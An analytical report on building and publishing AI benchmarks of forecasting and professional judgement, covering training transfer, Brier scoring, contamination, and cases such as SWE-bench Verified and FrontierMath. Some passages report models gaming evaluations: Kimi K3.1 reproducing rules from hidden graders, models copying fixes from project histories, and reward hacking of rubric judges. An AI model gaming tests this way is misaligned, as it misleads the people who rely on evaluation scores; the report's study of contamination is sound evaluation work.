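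Mercor now works for both the model developers and the companies that make assistants. It builds tests and training tasks for firms such as Harvey, which makes a legal assistant, using the same network of experts and the same methods as it does for the developers. Foody presents this as an advantage: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He also says that custom projects have separate teams and that the customer owns the resulting data. Our forecasting company could therefore hire Mercor to write a test and keep the questions to itself. But it would have much less control over what the experts learned about where models go wrong, and those experts might work for OpenAI next.

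### Does training in one profession help in others?

The most detailed evidence in favour comes from Surge AI, which sells training environments. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated support desk for a fictional computer parts shop. They trained GLM 4.6, a large open-weight model, on 1,000 tasks there, with 16 attempts at each. The model's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

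The model also improved on outside tests. Its score on another retail-support test rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, which is unsurprising because the work is so similar. More interestingly, its pass rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks that include grading coursework and managing servers. It completed 19 of those tasks on all three tries, up from 10. Mehta and colleagues think the realism of the environment helped, but they did not test this by training on a less realistic version.

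Mercor's experiment with 1,800 tasks raised the pass rate of another GLM model on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody says the gains carried over well to GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, and to an earlier Mercor test without data rooms. Both tests also consist of professional assignments, so these results don't show that the model became more capable in general.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a group led by a team at Meta, dispute the optimistic picture in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. In one series of runs, training in a simulated online shop raised the model's success rate there by 28.7 percentage points but lowered it from 21.9% to 17.0% on household tasks, from 18.0% to 13.8% on laboratory tasks and from 14.1% to 9.0% on a box-pushing puzzle.

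How training affected the model's performance in other environments seemed to depend on how much information the model had to sift through and how far ahead it had to plan. Realism was not the main factor, since training on the box-pushing puzzle hurt performance elsewhere less than training on the household tasks, which look much more like real life. When the researchers added irrelevant details to what the model saw, its performance in other environments usually improved.

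These findings conflict less than they seem to. Surge's simulated shop has more than 2,500 records and 23 tools, so it is also rich in information and requires a lot of planning. Surge's model was more than 40 times as large as Meta's. Liu and colleagues' environments were simple, and because there were only four, the team calls its evidence indicative. A commercial developer would also train on many environments at once. In the Meta experiments, performance on household tasks fell much less when the model had seen examples of them before training in the shop.

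Transfer may depend on the subject too. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports that training on mathematics, code and science carries over well, probably because pretraining data already includes so much about them, while training on abstract logic helps little elsewhere. It also warns that training only on very hard problems can make a model worse at simpler ones. One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain, however, said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as others.

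The design of the tasks may matter more for training judgement than the profession they come from. In Mercor's published series, every project contains all the files needed to answer, and under the standing instructions the model must attempt the task and can't ask for clarification. A lawyer with the same question might reply that the documents don't settle it, or ask the client for another contract. A model trained only on tasks like these would get no practice at recognising when it doesn't have enough evidence to answer.

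## Do tests of forecasting and professional judgement become training targets?

Tests of forecasting do become training targets. Since 2025, several research teams have trained models on thousands of questions about real events, using the same kind of scoring as forecasting tournaments, and the models became better forecasters. There is less evidence that tests of medical, legal and office work become training targets. Developers of general models report their scores on such tests, which shows that they care about the scores but doesn't show that they trained on the questions.

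### Four ways a test can shape a model

Suppose the forecasting company publishes its test of 500 old questions. A provider could train on those questions, or write or buy thousands of similar ones and train on those. It could also keep the test out of training and use the scores to decide which candidate model to release. Or it could notice that its model does badly on elections and assign more people to improving its election forecasts.

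| What the developer does with the test | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Trains on its questions | An admission, a model that can recite the questions or answers, or a much higher score on published questions than on new ones of the same kind |
| Trains on similar questions | Training or purchase records, or a large gain on this kind of work without gains on related kinds |
| Chooses which version to release | Records of the candidates' scores and the reasons for the choice |
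| Decides what to work on | The test's appearance in launch announcements, model cards or staff goals |

Training on the test questions mostly spoils the test, because a model that has memorised 500 outcomes need not be any better at forecasting the next one. Training on similar questions can teach the skill being tested, along with the quirks of the test's format. Developers can also raise a score without further training by choosing the version of a model that does best on the test. If ten equally good versions take a test on which luck typically moves a score by 2 points, the highest scorer will look about 3 points better than it is.

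Developers can easily get questions similar to those in a test. Barber and Denain report that Prime Intellect, which hosts a public library of training environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One of their interviewees thought the best people to write training tasks were probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used".

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

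Forecasting tests are unusually easy to turn into training because events supply the grades. Most use the squared-error rule from the secession example, which is called the Brier score. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, it is

$$(p - y)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose a model believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If it answers $p$, it can expect a score of

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = 0.21 + (p - 0.7)^2$$

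If a model estimates an event's probability at 0.7, answering 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and answering 0.9 gives 0.25. The model can't avoid the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event, but any answer other than its own estimate increases the penalty. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't proper. Under that rule, answering 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and answering 1 would give only 0.30, so training would produce a model that was always certain.

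As with the merger forecasts, honest answers score better only on average. Here, it takes about 84 questions to distinguish their advantage clearly from luck. A developer therefore needs many resolved questions, both to train a forecaster and to tell whether the training worked.

### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated by software. They gave the model each question with news headlines from before the forecast date and rewarded it for a low Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190. The model before this training scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's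 prices scored 0.151.

The main danger in such experiments is leakage, where the model learns the outcome instead of forecasting it. Turtel and colleagues set every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. They also used another OpenAI model to find test questions whose headlines gave away later news, and removed those questions. They trained the model on each question only once, because a second pass taught it what had happened.

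For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, a problem called leakage. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After cleaning, 52,183 questions remained, and the model trained on them got a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on 302 later questions.

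They also found that a proper score isn't always enough as a reward. For an open question, the model has to give an answer and say how likely it is to be right. Under their version of the Brier score, a guess that the model gives a 10% chance scores only 0.01 on average, barely above the zero for declining to guess. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. When they added a point for each correct answer, that share fell to about 4%, and the model became more accurate without losing calibration on their validation questions.

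Another way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. The model makes forecasts in the evening, and the system stores them until the outcomes appear the next day, then trains the model on the results. Three open models improved over successive rounds. The next-day deadline suits questions such as the highest temperature in Dallas, but not those that take longer to resolve, such as the Californian secession vote.

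More recent experiments also train the model to do its own research. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search an archive of news and forecast each event on several dates, seeing only articles available by each date. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. Training with only one date per event improved the model less, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event resolved.

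Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search the live web, with three layers of filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256 to the trained model's 0.254 (lower is better). This is hard to accept as a sign of skill, because answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Training did improve calibration, and it reduced the share of questions the model failed to answer from about a fifth to almost none.

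The company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and reported the results in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The trained model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic gathered the research for each question beforehand. Without that research and the forecasting tools, the gain from training was 3 points instead of 7.

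| Experiment | Training questions | Before | After | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.25 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Not given | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| Mantic (higher is better) | About 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 |

The scores can't be compared between rows because Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, and Mantic uses a logarithmic scale. The naive forecast gives every answer the same probability, except in Mantic's case, where it gives every event an 18.8% chance, the share of similar events that happened in the previous tournament.

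The forecasting company's analysts could ask about a thousand events within weeks, although the company would have to wait for the outcomes. But a provider doesn't need the company's questions to train a better forecaster, because it can take thousands from prediction markets and generate more from the news. Private questions would be most useful where they differ from public ones, for example by asking about a client's supplier instead of an election.

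### How standard training makes forecasters overconfident

A proper score can stop rewarding honest forecasts when a training method rescales it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method from the oil-company example, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which pushes the model's forecasts towards certainty.

Suppose the model believes an event has a 70% chance and its forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Squared error changes faster when a forecast is further from the outcome. The scores therefore vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does, in a ratio of 1.4 to 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation then weakens the lesson from the event not happening by more than twice as much. On average, the model learns as if the true chance were

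$$\frac{0.7/0.6}{0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4} \approx 0.84$$

Once the model's forecasts reach 84%, the same calculation gives a target of about 93%, so the forecasts keep moving towards 100%. Ye and colleagues derive the general formula, under which the distortion can take other forms when a question has more than two answers.

In one of Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of the forecasts with the standard method were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, though the model then sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese. Ye and colleagues found that the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's favoured outcome was correct, so a developer that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

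The simple fix is to leave out the division, as Mantic and Chandak and colleagues also did. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) goes further and drops the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty makes the model give up some forecast quality to stay similar to it. But a provider that just added forecasting questions to a standard training run could make its model more overconfident.

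### What carries over to other tasks

Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast also improved its calibration on three unrelated benchmarks: short factual questions, difficult science questions, and a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A general model trained this way might therefore be better at recognising when it doesn't know something, as people who welcome spillover hope, but better calibration doesn't mean that it knows more.

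Ye and colleagues found that training made their model slightly better at finding useful evidence, a gain that agents could use more directly. They saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and gave each set to other models that couldn't search. With the articles found after training, GPT-5.6 Terra's score improved from 0.623 to 0.612 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.649 to 0.638 (lower is better). More of the trained model's improvement, about 0.06, came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

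Neither experiment tested whether forecasting practice makes a model better at long autonomous tasks. Finding evidence and knowing when to doubt it should help an agent, but the measured gain in search is small. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that nobody had tested Chandak and colleagues' model in expert tournaments or with real money.

### AI and expert forecasters on ForecastBench

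ForecastBench is a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 250 questions from prediction platforms and 250 that software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI explains that contamination is impossible because the outcomes don't exist when the models answer. This applies only to current questions, because the institute publishes the old ones and a developer can train on them once the outcomes are known.

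In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The best system came from Cassi AI, and systems submitted by Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also reached this level. On 11 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the benchmark's 100-point index for prediction-platform questions, while the superforecasters scored 75.6.

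Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the people who made them worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment also argues that questions about footballers' goals or the warmest July on record are unlike those its clients ask.

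A newer comparison uses current human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but the best AI systems now forecast about as well as experts on the kinds of questions used in these tournaments.

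It is less clear what a model would learn from being trained for ForecastBench. Forecasters see the market's price for each prediction-platform question, so a model can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested.

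A developer that trained on these questions with the prices included might therefore produce a model that uses market prices well but forecasts poorly without them. Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training for this reason. The forecasting company's analysts would notice the weaker forecasts, because most of their questions have no market price.

The entries from SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind show that companies developing general models pay attention to ForecastBench. But the rules allow fine-tuning, extra tools and combinations of models, so the entries don't show that Grok or Gemini, as sold, received forecasting training. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the general models used in the best forecasting systems, such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, had not been explicitly trained for forecasting "to our knowledge". Mantic doesn't build those models, and newer ones have come out since, so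 its statement is only weak evidence about current practice.

### HealthBench, GDPval and the Harvey benchmark

Professional work rarely has as clear an outcome as a forecast, so tests of it usually depend on rubrics or comparisons. OpenAI's HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI also made GDPval, one of the tests on which Mercor reported gains. The Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark comes from the legal-assistant company Harvey, so in this case an assistant company's evaluation reached the developers of a general model.

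When Cursor announced Grok 4.7, it reported scores on all three kinds of work, using HealthBench Professional for medicine. SpaceXAI had already listed GDPval and the legal benchmark among the knowledge-work tests in its model card for Grok 4.6. This is good evidence that the tests influence what the two companies focus on. Cursor didn't say in its announcement whether the companies trained on the tests' questions, trained on similar tasks or used the scores to choose a version.

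Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% on the legal benchmark, far above the 2.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Grok on the medical one, with 60.5%. Targeted legal training would explain this, but so might the scoring. If a task counts only when the answer meets every criterion, a small difference in the share of criteria met can produce a large difference in scores. For example, if each task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met 83% of them would pass about 2% of the tasks, and one that met 92% would pass about 19%.

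Cursor reports GDPval results as Elo ratings, which are calculated from paired comparisons between models. Grok 4.7 scored 1,695 and Grok 4.6 scored 1,605. On the standard Elo scale, this gap means Grok 4.7 should win about 63% of their comparisons. Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 1,735, so Grok's lead in law did not extend to office work in general.

Companies already produce tasks that resemble these tests. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 testing results* (2026) describes GDPval+, the company's set of expert-written workplace tasks. On a sample of about 2,000 tasks, Grok 4.5 passed 29%, GPT-5.5 22% and Claude Opus 4.8 21%. At SpaceXAI's request, Grok ran inside Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent at the time. The other two models used different software, so some of Grok's lead may be due to the software.

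The Grok 4.6 model card also lists Mercor's APEX-Agents series. Mercor sells similar tasks for training, and its own experiment suggests they can greatly raise scores. A developer that bought them could truthfully say it had kept the test itself out of training.

A useful statement from a developer would therefore cover the questions themselves, whether the developer bought or wrote tasks modelled on the test, and how many versions of the model it tested before release. Cursor set a good precedent by being open about the CursorBench problem when it launched Grok 4.5.

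### Judgement without a clear answer

Many of the decisions people most want help with have no outcome that could show who was right. If a client settles a case on a lawyer's advice, nobody learns what the court would have decided. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their training because it was unclear how to grade them. The problem also arises in programming. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that several solutions may pass every test but some involve better trade-offs.

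A rubric can grade parts of such work. Mercor's comparison with human experts showed that an AI judge can usually tell whether a memo cites the right clause or gives the right liability limit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges are much less reliable when they compare whole answers. Current graders therefore seem good enough to train a model to include the right considerations, but probably not to train it to weigh them.

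Some developers are trying to grade a forecasting agent's reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained an agent on questions that would resolve only after training ended, so the outcomes could not serve as the reward. Another model graded each stage of the agent's research against a rubric, seeing only that stage and the beliefs the agent had carried into it. This gives the agent feedback immediately instead of months later. Han and colleagues, who built FutureWorld, criticise an earlier system of this kind because a good grade for the process isn't the same as an accurate forecast.

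Forecasting questions could help show whether such a rubric measures judgement. The company could have an AI judge grade the reasoning behind 1,000 forecasts before the outcomes were known, then compare the Brier scores of the best-graded and worst-graded forecasts. If the scores were about the same, the judge would probably be rewarding style. If the best-graded forecasts were more accurate, the company would have some reason to use the rubric on questions that never resolve. It would have to repeat the check during training to catch reward hacking.

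## Should a benchmark of judgement be published or withheld?

Whether to publish a benchmark of judgement depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to measure models should usually publish the method and the scores but withhold most of the questions, while someone who wants to improve models should publish most of the questions too. Withholding the questions does little to stop the benchmark from helping developers improve agents, because a developer that knows what a test covers can buy or write similar tasks.

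### The case for publishing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for sharing tasks, evaluation methods and results, even for autonomous agents. He accepts that this may attract investment in AI but believes it significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. Jim Babcock, quoted in the online discussion *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, points out that experts use test results to understand the current situation. A commenter in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* argues that anyone who wants to restrict AI needs measurable thresholds. Politicians who doubt that AI will matter much might still accept a rule that applies only once models reach a certain score.

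Others want benchmarks to change what developers work on. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's 2024 essay, thinks a good test of how well models help people find the truth could inspire long-running efforts to beat it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes testing AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation. Longterm Wiki's *Epistemic Virtue Evals*, a summary of that proposal, describes the tests as open benchmarks.

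Most of these benefits come from publishing the scores. Providers can compete to be the best calibrated on questions they have never seen, and a regulator can base a threshold on a private test. Publishing the questions matters more for scrutiny and replication, because it lets outsiders check the answers and rerun the test. Checking the answers is especially useful for judgement, where the right answer is often one expert's opinion. If a rubric treats settling a lawsuit as the right advice, other lawyers should have a chance to disagree.

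### The case for withholding

The usual reason for withholding questions is contamination, and the recent evidence of it is strong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. It gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test.

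When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since the model could probably have answered some of those questions without having seen them beforehand. But two of the other models lost less than two points.

Agents show similar signs. An audit described in the same paper found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in the test's hidden graders. Its predecessor never did this. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

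The other reason to withhold a benchmark is that it gives developers something to aim at. A contributor to *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* argues that benchmarks probably speed up AI development slightly, by setting clear targets, giving companies better ways to measure progress and encouraging investment. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told the builder of one benchmark that she saw no safety benefit in it. She thinks no scientific result will persuade lawmakers unless it comes with policies and enforcement.

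Neither of them measures how much a benchmark speeds anything up, and one experiment suggests that the questions may contribute little. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned a small Olmo 3 model on copied or reworded versions of half the items in a benchmark. On some benchmarks, its scores rose by about 20% on both the half it had trained on and the half it hadn't. Its scores on related benchmarks usually did not rise, which suggests that it had mostly learned to do well on one test and had gained little that an agent could use.

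That experiment used logic puzzles, murder mysteries and short programs, so it doesn't settle the question for judgement. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting questions did improve calibration on unrelated tests, but the questions came from the news, not from a published benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a corrected version of an earlier programming test. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, chosen from 1,699 candidates after three software engineers had reviewed each one. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

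On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as the name of a function. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

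Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a setting that was in the project's release notes but not in the instructions. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the extent of the contamination is unclear.

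Withholding the benchmark would not have prevented this, because the fixes were in public code before anyone built the test. The forecasting company's old questions have the same weakness, because even if the company keeps the wording private, newspapers have already reported whether each event happened.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It retracted the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

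Outsiders had noticed problems sooner. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the test. A commenter on that post audited the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers but got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the test before OpenAI did because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Publishing the test made this scrutiny possible but did not make the maintainers act on it.

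### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them private, that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI funded the benchmark, but Epoch could not disclose this without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was the sponsor.

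In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both questions and solutions. For a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finishing, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

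Epoch acknowledged in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that it had only a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the material. A company that promises not to train on problems may still use them to choose between versions of a model, an advantage its competitors would lack. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score for o3 was accurate. But he said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

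Later results give little sign that OpenAI trained on its share. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on problems whose solutions it didn't have. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On the hardest problems, called Tier 4, it solved 55% of the ones OpenAI had never received and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

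The main set had only 53 held-out solutions, against 237 that OpenAI could see. With so few, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 15 percentage points, so the holdout can reveal only a large advantage. The held-out problems might also be easier or harder than the rest. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for models from companies that had access to neither.

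Keeping the problems private also made mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a true rate of 10% to be cautious. After an AI-assisted review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338, of which 12 are public. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version therefore ranked models reasonably well but understated how much mathematics they could do.

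The public test did not do much better. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI audited the benchmark 18 months after its release, and Epoch had estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%. In both cases, a systematic audit revealed the scale of the problem, and the maker of a private test can pay for one. For a judgement test, the auditors should include experts who are likely to disagree with the people who wrote the answers.

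### Designs between the two

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's maker puts in its files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. Researchers introduced the idea in 2022 with the benchmark BIG-bench, and many later benchmarks have used it. It works only if developers filter for the string and nobody removes it when copying the questions. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench string. This shows that they trained on text containing the string, but that text could have been a blog post about testing rather than the benchmark itself.

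Dave Orr of Google said in that discussion that Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not a canary is present. This catches copies that have lost their canary but may miss reworded questions. Orr would personally use both methods.

A benchmark can publish sample questions and keep the rest private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes its methods, its results and about ten to twenty sample grammar questions per language, none of which were part of the scored test. The samples let readers see what the questions are like, but developers can see them too. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on a large enough public sample, or on imitations of it, can also raise scores on the private questions. Those questions would then no longer measure what a model can do on unfamiliar work, even if they stayed secret.

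A benchmark can publish its questions and withhold the answers, which *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists as a separate category of access. A developer can still get answers by hiring experts or using a strong model to write them. *Hashmarks* proposes a way to test models in sensitive fields without exposing the correct answers. The benchmark publishes scrambled versions of them, which a computer can compare with a model's scrambled answer. That could suit a question with one exact answer that is hard to guess, but it would not hide the answer to a yes-or-no question, and it couldn't grade a page of advice.

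A benchmark's maker can have a trusted organisation run the test or give copies only to approved researchers. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, warn that relying on a third party makes independent verification harder. They add that restricted tests can still reach training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains on another model's outputs. FrontierMath also shows that the third party may depend on money from a company it tests.

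The makers of Financial Touchstone, a test based on companies' annual reports, kept the questions and answers off the web until its formal release. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used the test to compare twenty models, and looked for contamination by comparing models with different training cut-off dates. It acknowledges that a test can become partly contaminated within a few months. Delaying release therefore allows one reliable comparison and leaves a public record others can check, but it doesn't provide a lasting measure of progress.

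ForecastBench avoids contamination by asking about future events, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies the same idea to 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. But someone has to keep supplying new questions, and Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that changing the questions makes it harder to compare models over time. This approach also leaves out decisions that later events can't show to be right or wrong.

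Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's questions as numbers instead of words, because ordinary training needs the words. The numbers are those a model computes internally when it reads a question, and from which it generates the answer. Other models would need the numbers translated into their own internal format. The idea has two likely weaknesses. Commercial APIs normally accept text, not internal numbers, so outsiders couldn't test most leading models this way. And a model that can answer a question from the numbers could probably also be told to repeat the question.

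### How a private test leaks when someone runs it

Testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to its provider, so if the forecasting company tests models from five providers, five other companies receive a copy. The standard contracts for paid API access protect the test reasonably well, provided the forecasting company hasn't agreed to share its traffic or evaluations in return for free use.

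Practical difficulties can lead a test's maker to accept weaker protection. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch had trouble running GPT-5.2 Pro through the API, so it entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, including the 20 it was withholding from OpenAI. OpenAI's terms would have allowed it to train on those problems if they were entered through a personal account with training switched on. A test's maker should therefore decide in advance which accounts its staff may use.

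Web search can also leak a withheld benchmark, because a model's query can contain part of a question. Epoch lets models search while they work on FrontierMath, which it considers fair because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look things up too. Models can also find part of an answer online. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

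Grading answers may expose more of a benchmark than giving the test does. A short program can check answers to FrontierMath, but a judgement test usually needs an AI judge to compare each answer with a rubric. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider receives the question, the rubric and any reference answer, which is nearly everything a developer would need to build a training task from a test of decision quality. The benchmark's maker can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, after checking that the judge's marks agree with those of human experts.

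### A new test of 500 decisions

Suppose the forecasting company pays experts to write 500 cases, each containing a decision, the evidence available at the time and a rubric. In one, a manufacturer must decide whether to drop a supplier that is short of cash. At $1,000 a case, within the usual price range for training tasks, the set costs $500,000.

| Aim | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Measure models | The method, all scores and 20 sample cases | 480 cases |
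| Improve models | 400 cases with rubrics, and a guide to writing more | 100 cases |
| Avoid helping agents | Nothing | All 500 cases, the description and the scores |

To measure models, the company could use 320 of the private cases regularly and keep 160 in reserve, running the reserve perhaps once a year. If a model passes about half the cases, its regular score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the regular cases leaked, models would score higher on them than on the reserve, but the company could detect the leak only if it raised the regular score by more than about 9.5 points. With a reserve of 80, the leak would have to add about 12 points.

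This check would miss a developer that trained on imitations, because both groups of cases would become easier. Altered cases are a better test for that. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The company could add a bank guarantee to the supplier case, so that keeping the supplier becomes the better decision, and see whether the model still recommends dropping the supplier. It could also replace 100 cases a year for about $100,000 and publish the retired ones so that outsiders can check the experts' reasoning.

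If the company wants to improve models, it should publish most of the cases and accept that scores on them will soon mean little. Four hundred cases are few compared with the thousands of questions in most of the forecasting experiments, so the guide may be worth more than the cases. The 100 private cases would show whether models had merely memorised the published ones, but to find out whether judgement had improved in general, the company would need a test written by other people in a different format.

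Hiding the cases while publishing a leaderboard would do little to avoid helping agents, because the leaderboard still gives developers a target and they can pay for their own cases. To avoid helping, the company would have to use the test only internally, for example to choose which model its assistant runs on. It would then give up any influence over providers and any outside check on its experts. The benefit would probably be small, because developers already buy professional tasks in far larger numbers.

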